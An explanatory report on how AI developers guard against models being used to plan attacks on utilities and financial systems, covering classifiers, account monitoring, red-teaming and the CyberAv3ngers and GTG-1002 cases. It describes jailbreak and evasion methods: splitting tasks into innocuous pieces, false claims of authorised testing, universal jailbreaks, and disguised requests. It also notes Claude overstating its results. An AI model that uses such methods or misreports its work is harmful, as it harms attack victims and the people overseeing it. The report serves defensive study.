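# Safeguards against the use of AI models to plan attacks on critical infrastructure, and the part of outside security firms

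## Critical infrastructure, attack plans and the layers of protection

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger the public or the economy, such as power, water, telecommunications and payments. People have used general-purpose AI models, the kind behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, to research, plan and carry out attacks on these systems. The companies that build the models try to prevent this with safeguards, which are measures that stop, detect or limit harmful use. They also rely on outsiders: security firms that attack the models to find weaknesses, specialists who know what an attacker would struggle to learn, and investigators who work out after an intrusion how the attackers used a model.

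The damage so far is modest. In August 2026, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in critical infrastructure, during a run of attacks on American water systems. According to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, the attackers affected water pressure in some towns and officials issued precautionary boil-water advisories. Security specialists told Axios that AI had reduced the time and expertise hackers need to understand specialised equipment, but had not fundamentally changed how they break in.

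### Office networks and machinery

Information technology (IT) handles an organisation's records and communications, while operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical processes. In a water utility, the IT includes a billing network that holds customer accounts and meter readings. The OT includes pump controllers, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers, which start and stop the pumps and keep the pressure within limits. The two systems are separate, with different equipment and often different staff. Ransomware that locks the billing network delays the bills but doesn't stop the water. An intruder who takes over the pump controllers can change the pressure in the mains without the billing office noticing. Many utilities do link the two systems, typically so that managers can read plant data from their desks. An intruder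 may enter through the office network and then try to reach the OT through the link, as one did at the water utility of Monterrey in Mexico.

An intruder who reaches a controller still needs to know how to do harm with it. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, published by Help Net Security, draws this point from the security company Kaspersky's roundup of roughly forty incidents in the second quarter of 2026, most of them ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware. In one of the few that reached machinery, an intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed refrigeration compressors by flooding them with liquid carbon dioxide, and engineers spent most of a week on the rebuild. The attack required some knowledge of refrigeration. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, could spread by USB stick, but its makers had not written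 the function that opens a valve. Two incidents are weak evidence for a general rule, but they fit the longer record, in which few of the many people who wanted to wreck a plant have managed it.

### Three kinds of plan, and what the usage policies forbid

The help an attacker might ask of a model varies with the type of attack. A physical attack, for instance on a substation, depends on sites, materials and access, and may involve no hacking. A network intrusion aimed at operational technology (OT) requires a way into the network and knowledge of the physical process that the OT controls. An attack on a bank or payment system mostly stays within IT, because the records and transactions are themselves the target, so general hacking skill is probably more useful there than in an attack on a pumping station.

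Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026, in force since 20 November) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) each forbid all three plans, under different headings.

| Plan | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical attack | Destruction or disruption of critical infrastructure; violence against people or property; weapons and explosives | Terrorism or violence; weapons; destruction of another's property | Terrorism; violence or its incitement; harm to others' infrastructure |
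| Intrusion aimed at OT | Disruption of power grids, water treatment and similar facilities; exploiting vulnerabilities without the owner's authorisation; malware | Compromise or breach of another's system, including malicious or abusive cyber activity | Malware and phishing; interference with others' infrastructure or services |
| Attack on banks or payments | Unauthorised access to financial systems; denial-of-service attacks; fraud | Compromise or breach of another's system; fraud and scams | Phishing; disruption of others' services; fraud |

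Only Anthropic names power grids and water treatment. The same wording already appeared in its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect in June of that year. OpenAI uses the term "critical infrastructure" in one place, a list of areas where customers may not automate high-stakes actions without human review. Google does not use the term.

These differences hardly matter for an overt attack plan, but they matter more for security testing that a system's owner has agreed to. Anthropic exempts such testing from its ban on compromising computer systems. OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners case by case, and Google says it may make exceptions on educational or scientific grounds, or where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm.

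### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks which weaknesses testers most often find where a water utility's office network meets its pump controllers. This request is dual-use because a defender and an attacker might both make it in the same words. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports that its members generally use several layers of safeguards against misuse, and each layer relies on different information.

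The usage policy comes first because the other layers take their definitions from it. It contains rules but no information about the user. Anthropic's rules permit or prohibit the water question depending on whether the utility has authorised the work, and the wording of the question doesn't show whether it has.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and refusals, then reinforce the behaviour with ratings from people or another AI system. Some try to train the model to explain a type of weakness and its remedy but withhold operational detail. The trained model relies on the text of the conversation and any instructions from the business that runs the application, so it usually cannot verify a user's claim to be the utility's auditor. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that refusal training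 changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. A jailbreak is an input that exploits this gap to get help the model's safeguards should have blocked.

A classifier is a separate model, or a detector reading the main model's internal state, that flags or blocks harmful exchanges. It can score the question, the answer or both, and the developer decides what happens above a given score. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes an alternative to blocking, which is to add instructions to Claude in real time to steer its reply. Detectors that read the internal state take little computing power to run, but developers typically have to retrain them for each new version of the model. A classifier that scores each exchange separately can miss a plan that no single exchange contains. The Forum warns that users can break a harmful project into steps that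 look benign, or spread it over several accounts.

Because attack planning is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly innocent exchanges. In an invented example, 100 of ten million exchanges belong to an attack plan, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It catches 95 harmful exchanges and flags about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If every flag led to a block, nearly all the blocked users would be engineers, students and defenders. Refusing a legitimate request is called over-refusal. A developer can reduce it by raising the classifier's threshold, but the classifier will then miss more attackers.

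Account monitoring is the review of behaviour across an account's conversations, and it can lead to a ban or a report to the authorities. At this layer, the water question is reviewed alongside the account's other conversations. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for behaviour that looks harmful only in aggregate. Its investigators also compare account activity with threat data from outside the company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations. Google combines automated detection with human review. According to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, repeated violations may lead to restrictions, which the user can appeal.

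Monitoring tends to detect misuse late, because a pattern takes several conversations to form and the user has the answers by then. It also covers only the company's own models, so if a user takes half the project to another developer's model, neither company has the full record. Nor does an account reliably show who is using it. Techzine reported that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign users from two new Anthropic models, and the company had to withdraw both because it had no immediate way to verify who its users were.

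Restricted access, the release of a model or capability only to vetted users, is the layer in which the developer gathers evidence about the person or organisation in advance. It sits last in the sequence because it mostly serves people whom the earlier layers have blocked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers:

- Defense Access, open to individuals and organisations, covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real.
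- Red Team Access admits up to 75 people per organisation for authorised penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission.
- Specialized Access admits up to 25 people per organisation for high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfer infrastructure. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Individuals verify their identity with a government-issued photo ID. Organisations that want to do offensive work also supply evidence such as testing accreditations, staff certifications or redacted reports of earlier tests. The engineer at the water utility would normally belong in Defense Access, since operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the highest tier. No one can apply for permission to plan physical-world damage, which remains forbidden in every tier.

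Vetting establishes who applied, but it cannot establish what an approved user will do later, or for whom. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) page lists the risks that someone will divert advanced capabilities or compel a member to hand over access, and the company requires most members to accept data retention so that it can keep monitoring them. The Forum adds that applicants can fabricate credentials, that people change employers, and that legitimate organisations have insider threats too. Strict vetting requirements may also exclude a small utility that lacks the staff to meet them, while a large one keeps the tool.

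### Why infrastructure requests are hard to judge

An engineer may ask how a pump controller fails so she can keep it running, an auditor so he can list the failures, and an attacker so he can cause one. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, states that misuse is possible because generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones. Engineers are not a negligible group among these users. Help Net Security reports Kaspersky's view that industrial firms already bring their operational technology (OT) problems to public models.

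The Frontier Model Forum suggests looking at the context of a request: who is asking, what kind of target it concerns, and whether the help would remove a bottleneck, a step that usually stops attackers. Conversations usually don't show who the user is, and often don't show the target either. Recognising a bottleneck requires knowledge of the sector, which is one reason developers seek outside advice.

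Much of the relevant knowledge is also public, in manuals, standards and incident reports. Some argue that a model which repeats a manual therefore adds nothing, and that refusing only hinders engineers. Developers' own risk thresholds partly reflect this view. They are generally based on uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other means available, and Amazon counts only uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools. Others object that published knowledge still takes time to find and understand. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Axios that attackers might once have had to obtain a device, or pore over its technical manuals, before they could target it successfully.

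The objection looks stronger for operational technology (OT) than for ordinary office systems, because intruders have tended to lack knowledge of the industrial process. The fact that the information is public is a fair defence of a textbook explanation of how pumps and controllers work, but a poor one of help that finds the right page for a particular target and explains it. Consultants preparing authorised tests also need that target-specific help, so no rule about specificity will cleanly separate them from attackers.

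### The outside parties

A red team is a group asked to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers hire security firms to do this to their models, and the Frontier Model Forum sees an advantage in firms that have tested several developers' products and can compare them. The developer pays for the work and agrees its scope, which matters when judging favourable results. Anthropic runs bug bounties, a looser arrangement, through the platform HackerOne, including some for finding vulnerabilities in its classifiers.

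Sector specialists can judge which knowledge is dangerous. A grid engineer who has never written a jailbreak may still be the right person to say whether an answer would help an attacker. Specialists are most useful early, when a developer is writing its policy or collecting examples to train a classifier.

Incident investigators examine an attack after it has happened, as the security firms Gambit and Dragos did with the Mexican intrusions. Unlike laboratory tests, their investigations can show what an intruder did with a model's output on a real network. But they study only cases that came to light, and a plan that a safeguard stopped early may leave them nothing to examine.

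Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, test models before or after release. The two jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. Government institutes do not depend on developers' fees, but they need the developer to give them access to test a model before release.

Uninvited testers do not need anyone's agreement, and the developer cannot prepare for them. They see what an ordinary customer would see, as the GAO's staff did in a covert test of four chatbots. However, OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking without prior authorisation, so independent researchers risk losing their accounts. Uninvited testers also see only part of the system. If they get a harmful answer, they know that the refusal training and the classifier failed on that occasion, but they may never learn whether account monitoring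 later flagged the conversation.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers may give it structured hacking challenges, run it on a simulated network, or hold a controlled trial in which some people work with the model and others with a search engine. They often switch off the safeguards and supply hacking tools to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. A safeguard test measures whether the protections on a released model work, so testers need the version customers will use, with its classifiers running. They can examine one component, such as by measuring a classifier's recall (the share of harmful exchanges it catches) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct), or they can attack the whole system at once. The Frontier Model Forum prefers whole-system tests for reflecting real conditions, since components that work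 individually can still fail in combination.

Results from capability tests and safeguard tests are not interchangeable. If a model with its safeguards off takes over a simulated utility network, the developer learns how much the safeguards have to hold back, but little about whether a member of the public could get the same help. If the released version then refuses every harmful request in a safeguard test, it still has the ability, and a better jailbreak might bring it out. Confusing the two tests can also give false reassurance, because a model that refuses during a capability test scores as though it were incapable.

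Both kinds of test have limitations. Simulated networks often have no defenders, so success on them can overstate what a model would achieve against a staffed utility. Question sets become less informative over time, either because the answers leaked into training data or because every new model scores near the top. The Forum expects safeguard tests to stay informative for longer, but attackers keep developing new ways around protections, so a pass may mean little a few months later. A figure from either kind of test is hard to interpret unless the testers say which version they used and whether they left the classifiers on.

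## Account monitoring: the CyberAv3ngers bans and the 2025 espionage campaign

The public learns what account monitoring has caught only when a developer publishes a case. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that CyberAv3ngers, a group that had already attacked water systems, had used ChatGPT mostly to ask questions. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign whose operators had Claude do most of the hacking and whose targets included financial institutions.

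### The CyberAv3ngers accounts

CyberAv3ngers is a hacking group that public reports link to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. In November 2023 it compromised programmable logic controllers at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the following month its attack in County Mayo, Ireland, left people without water for two days. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Iranian Hackers Used ChatGPT to Plan ICS Attacks*, the attacks were not sophisticated, because many organisations leave industrial controllers exposed to the internet with default passwords that are easy to find. The US government has offered up to $10 million for information on the group.

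OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) gives seventeen examples of requests from the banned accounts. Six sought information for reconnaissance, such as which industrial equipment is common in Jordan, which electricity companies operate there, and which default passwords certain devices come with. The others sought help with writing and debugging scripts, finding vulnerabilities, hiding code from security software, and collecting passwords from a computer the attacker has already broken into.

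OpenAI concluded that its models had given the group no new capability and only "limited, incremental" help, all of it obtainable with public tools that don't use AI. That is believable for a group that already knew how to get into water systems with default passwords. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it gave examples of the group's requests without indicating which ones ChatGPT refused. Comparing the models with public tools also doesn't account for any time the models saved. The list of questions was probably more useful to defenders than the bans, because some questions pointed to Jordan and Central Europe, while the group's known targets had mostly been associated with Israel, the United States and Ireland.

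*Influence and cyber operations* (2024), the full OpenAI report in which the case appeared, attributes the detection to a tip-off rather than to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also relied on an unnamed "credible source" to connect the accounts to CyberAv3ngers. It did not say how many accounts there were or how long the group had used them. The case is decent evidence that a developer can act on a good tip, but not that OpenAI would have found the group without one.

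### GTG-1002

Anthropic assesses with high confidence that the group it calls GTG-1002 is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group had roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, with technology corporations and government agencies among the victims, but did not report a breach of any financial institution. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic analysis, adds that the group compromised critical infrastructure but does not name the sector.

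The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets Claude write and run code on its own. After a person entered a target, the framework divided the work into small technical tasks and handed them to separate instances of Claude, which ran ordinary open-source security tools and reported back. A person reviewed the results before the operation moved to a riskier stage. In a shorter public summary with the same title, Anthropic estimated that these reviews took perhaps four to six decisions per hacking campaign. In one sequence in the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

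Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators had to check its results because it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery.

Refusal training did not stop the operation. The operators said they were testing defences for legitimate security firms, a claim the model could not verify, and no single instance of the model received enough of the plan to reveal its purpose.

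Anthropic says that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Logan Graham, head of its Frontier Red Team, gave details in sworn testimony to Congress in December 2025, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic's detection systems include classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, pattern-matching rules that analysts normally use to recognise malware. One of these systems prompted a human investigation within two weeks of the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also took steps to share technical traces of the attack with partners, including other AI developers with which it has threat-sharing agreements. Some of the accounts may therefore have stayed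 open for about three weeks after the first attack.

### What outsiders doubted

Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign had a mixed reception. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, reported that many people in the security industry were underwhelmed and thought AI's actual role was unclear.

The most practical complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, also objected that the attackers' techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had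 given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has sharing agreements. That answer is reasonable for those partners, but it doesn't help a small bank or water utility outside the agreements, and the public still can't check Anthropic's account.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign. But she pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to intervene.

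The 80 to 90% figure deserves some caution, because Klein told CyberScoop that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. The full report applies the figure to tactical work, which excludes building the framework. This is easier to defend than the public summary's version, which applies the figure to the whole campaign. Anthropic also corrected the summary the day after publication. It had given the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, but there were thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

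Some critics questioned how autonomous the model had been. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* cites researchers who had found that AI agents could not yet perform multi-step tasks without human input. Later evidence counts against this objection, although it again comes from Anthropic. The company's September 2026 misuse report describes criminals who used AI agents for nearly all of the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers of one software provider, in about 34 hours.

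Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the disclosure a marketing stunt. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the AI scientist Yann LeCun accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in appearing vigilant, but that doesn't make its account false. The critics mostly disputed how new and how autonomous the attack was, not whether it took place.

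The attribution to China rests partly on circumstantial evidence. Klein cited infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese operations, targets that suited the Ministry of State Security, and operators who kept office hours and took weekends off. He said he could not disclose everything. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group with its own private models would choose a major American one, whose developer was likely to notice. She suggested the group may have wanted publicity. China's Foreign Ministry said the country does not support hacking.

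### How separate requests become a pattern

Most of the CyberAv3ngers requests, taken alone, could have come from an engineer, a student or an auditor, but a reviewer who sees all of them has much more evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are five times as likely as other users to ask each of five kinds of question. If a user asks one of these questions, the chance that the account is an attacker's is only about 1 in 20,000. If the user asks all five, the odds rise fivefold with each question, or 3,125 times in total, to about 1 to 32.

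That would justify human review but not a ban. Suppose the account also connects through a server that a security firm has tied to earlier attacks, and that attackers are a hundred times as likely as other users to do so. The odds that the account belongs to an attacker are then about three to one.

The multiplication is valid only if the questions are independent, and in practice they aren't. An engineer who asks about one controller is likely to ask about several, so evidence accumulates more slowly than in the example. An honest penetration tester can also produce much of the same pattern. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a known server or a victim's report, is therefore particularly valuable.

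An investigation starts when an automated system flags an account or someone sends a tip about it. Reviewers cannot read everything in the account, so they often start from summaries written by an AI model. In its 2024 investigations, OpenAI had ChatGPT translate, categorise and summarise attackers' conversations. The company says its AI tools cut some steps from days to minutes, but that the work still required intensive human judgement. Investigators then look for other accounts that share the same infrastructure or habits, and decide whether to ban them. The conversations may also identify the victims, because an operator who has a model attack a network must tell it which one.

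Guru and colleagues show in the most detail what such a review can extract. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added the components because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing, as with a user who has built working malware but has no known victim yet. The score ranks cases by how concerning they are and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

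The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk, with a correlation of only 0.27. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 while using 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them by chaining the techniques together with little human involvement. A better warning sign was asking the model for help with lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised computer to others in the same network. Only 54 accounts did this, and they averaged a score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample.

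The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and had enough detail to classify, so the figures don't cover attackers whom monitoring missed. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

### Exchange with security firms and other developers

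AI developers typically see attackers in the middle of their preparations. OpenAI reported that attackers most often came to its models after setting up email and internet access but before releasing any malware. Email providers and security firms have a better view of the earlier and later stages, so they and AI developers benefit greatly from sharing tips with each other.

The source of the CyberAv3ngers tip is unknown, but OpenAI's 2024 report gives more detail on a similar case. In May 2024, an outside security team told the company that SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, was sending malicious emails to OpenAI employees. OpenAI examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using the same infrastructure for scripting and vulnerability research. OpenAI credits the security firm Proofpoint with a picture of one of the emails but does not name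 the team that sent the tip.

Information from a developer can also help others. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed websites belonging to an Iranian influence operation. OpenAI used Microsoft's report to find related ChatGPT accounts and discovered that the same people were writing posts for X and Instagram. After OpenAI shared this, Meta confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to an Iranian campaign from 2021. Nobody had publicly connected the two operations before.

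These exchanges are largely voluntary. OpenAI reports having disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and it shares its findings with partners when it considers this appropriate. Graham asked Congress for stronger channels between AI developers and the government, like those that critical infrastructure sectors already have.

### Fast attacks, new accounts and stolen keys

Many attacks are over in much less than two weeks, though that may be a respectable time for detecting a disguised operation. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, intruders went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, a criminal network used a single stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. The network also claimed that it could remotely control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's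 customers. Monitoring alone cannot keep up with attacks this fast, and Anthropic has since added classifiers that block some cyber requests in real time on its most capable models.

A ban also doesn't stop a user from opening another account. After banning one Chinese-speaking group in 2026, Anthropic set up additional monitoring for related activity, so it presumably expected some of the users to try again. Some attackers build up little account history. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes Russian-speaking malware developers who used temporary email addresses to open accounts for single sessions, making small improvements each time. OpenAI still found them, but any one account would have shown little activity to review.

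Bans sometimes disrupt an operation. When OpenAI cut off an influence campaign in June 2024, the social media accounts it had identified stopped posting for the duration of the election periods in the EU, the UK and France. That campaign depended on a steady supply of generated text, whereas skilled hackers who use a model for occasional debugging would probably manage more easily without one.

Stolen credentials are a harder problem, because the developer can no longer assume that an account's history belongs to one user. Anthropic reports that a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. The attacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners. To stop such an attacker, the developer has to disable a key that an innocent customer may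 rely on, and banning the whole account would punish the victim.

A sharing agreement may help a developer recognise attackers who were banned from another developer's service, but if the attackers run an open model on their own computers, no developer is monitoring their conversations.

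## A classifier built with US nuclear specialists, and its extension to cyber misuse

OpenAI and Anthropic banned the CyberAv3ngers and GTG-1002 accounts after the users had already received a good deal of help. A classifier can intervene earlier, while the model is still writing its answer, but the developer must first define what counts as a dangerous conversation. The best-documented case of outside specialists supplying that definition is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. That work concerns nuclear weapons, not utilities, and the classifier treats ordinary conversations about nuclear power as benign.

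### Building the nuclear classifier

Much of the information that makes a nuclear conversation dangerous is secret, so Anthropic could not define such conversations alone. Its partnership with NNSA began in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. According to Anthropic, the agency then used this testing to compile a list of risk indicators that distinguish possible weapons development from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with a private company.

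NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could share its real data and they used invented conversations instead. Anthropic generated concerning and benign test prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) from examples that NNSA supplied. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores agreed with the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), synthetic prompts were used for training as well as testing.

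Anthropic offered to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Its public announcement leaves out the indicators, presumably because they would help people avoid detection.

### Test results and live use

In a preliminary test on synthetic prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The absence of false alarms is limited evidence of how the classifier would perform on live traffic. The three figures are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were harmful, so a set of 300 would contain roughly 80 benign prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations would label all 80 correctly nearly half the time, yet that error rate would overwhelm reviewers on live traffic. Anthropic does not say whether it kept any prompts out of the refinement cycle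 for the final measurement.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of Claude's live traffic, where it did raise false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these flags with hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together and so has more context.

The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately concerning prompts and did not know it was running. That was a useful blind test, though someone hiding a weapons project would probably write less alarming prompts. The announcement does not give detection or false-alarm rates for live traffic. A detection rate would be hard to measure, since nobody labels the harmful conversations the classifier misses.

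The procedure would probably transfer to power and water systems better than the results would. Engineers from a utility could write a list of indicators, and secrecy would restrict them less than it did NNSA. But few people have an innocent need for detailed help with a nuclear weapon, whereas engineers and auditors need detailed help with pump controllers every day. Indicators for a water system would therefore have to distinguish attackers from legitimate users who ask for much the same thing.

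### Constitutional classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic describe a more general way to build a classifier. The developer first writes a constitution, a set of rules describing which categories of content are harmful and which are permissible. A language model then generates synthetic training conversations from these rules. The developer uses data augmentation to turn each conversation into many variants, and adds a large amount of harmless material to reduce false alarms. If a new threat appears, the developer can revise the rules and generate new training data without waiting to collect examples of real attacks.

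The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's input, and the other read the model's output as it appeared, so it could stop an answer partway through. The input classifier also looked for attempts to get around the output classifier.

In automated tests, the two classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025). An earlier prototype had survived thousands of hours of red-teaming, but when Anthropic put a version online for a week in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single technique that needed no changes between questions.

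In a May 2025 report, Anthropic assumes that people trying to misuse a model for weapons would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, since a trick that works once would not help them much. This reasoning is weaker for cyberattacks, where one working exploit may be enough.

The first system also increased the cost of computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of live queries.

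### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by attacking the older design. They found that its main weakness was checking inputs and outputs separately. The input classifier could miss a request scattered through harmless material, and the output classifier could miss an answer whose meaning depended on the question. These disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two such disguises. The researchers still considered the weakness serious, because the gap between the two lower scores suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduced the model's performance less.

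They first replaced the input and output checks with one exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This worked better but used 50% more compute, because a larger model had to read every answer. To reduce the compute, they split the checks into two stages. A classifier that needs little compute reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms, since a flag there leads to a second check, not a refusal.

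In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a detector that uses the model's internal state. At each token, or fragment of text, the probe multiplies numbers the model has already computed by learned weights and adds up the results, which adds almost no computation. It averages this score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also assesses the exchange. The final score is then 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

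Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Live queries refused |
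|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the lower cost, as the evidence for better security rests on very few jailbreaks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four high-risk jailbreaks on average, but roughly one time in nine they would produce one or none by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounties partway through the series.

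The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the original system's 0.38%, but the researchers' own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement seems to predate the new design. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. It includes correct refusals as well as false ones, though nearly all are probably false because harmful requests are so rare.

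No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,736 hours of attempts. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found some for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. The UK and US government institutes and the research group FAR.AI also attacked various versions, but the paper does not report their results separately. Every question concerned weapons of mass destruction, so the tests do not directly measure how well the design would stop an attack on a power grid.

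### A second check on the false alarms

The second stage matters because it can remove most of the false flags. In the invented example of 100 harmful exchanges among ten million, a single classifier raised 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. If a second check kept 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones, about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain. Nearly half of the flags would then be correct, but the system would miss about ten harmful exchanges instead of five.

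This assumes that the two checks err independently, so the second is no more likely to misjudge a conversation that the first misjudged. In practice the errors often overlap. If both checks react to any mention of a pump controller, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes. If it keeps 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, 2,000 of them remain beside the 90 correct ones, and only about 4% of the remaining flags are correct.

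In the December trial, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges therefore ended in a refusal, which is close to the 1% in the example. The trial could not show how many harmful exchanges the second stage let through.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the separate classifier agreed less often than two separate classifiers did, probably because the probe uses the model's internal state while the others use only text, so combining them worked better. But the researchers measured agreement on jailbreak attempts, so the finding concerns missed attacks and gives little evidence about whether both checks would stop the same innocent engineer.

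A newer Anthropic method shows how hard independence is to get. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

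On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, ten million conversations would produce about 100,000 false flags. That would be intolerable if each flag blocked a user, but self-assessment only marks conversations for investigation, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out harmful conversations that both missed.

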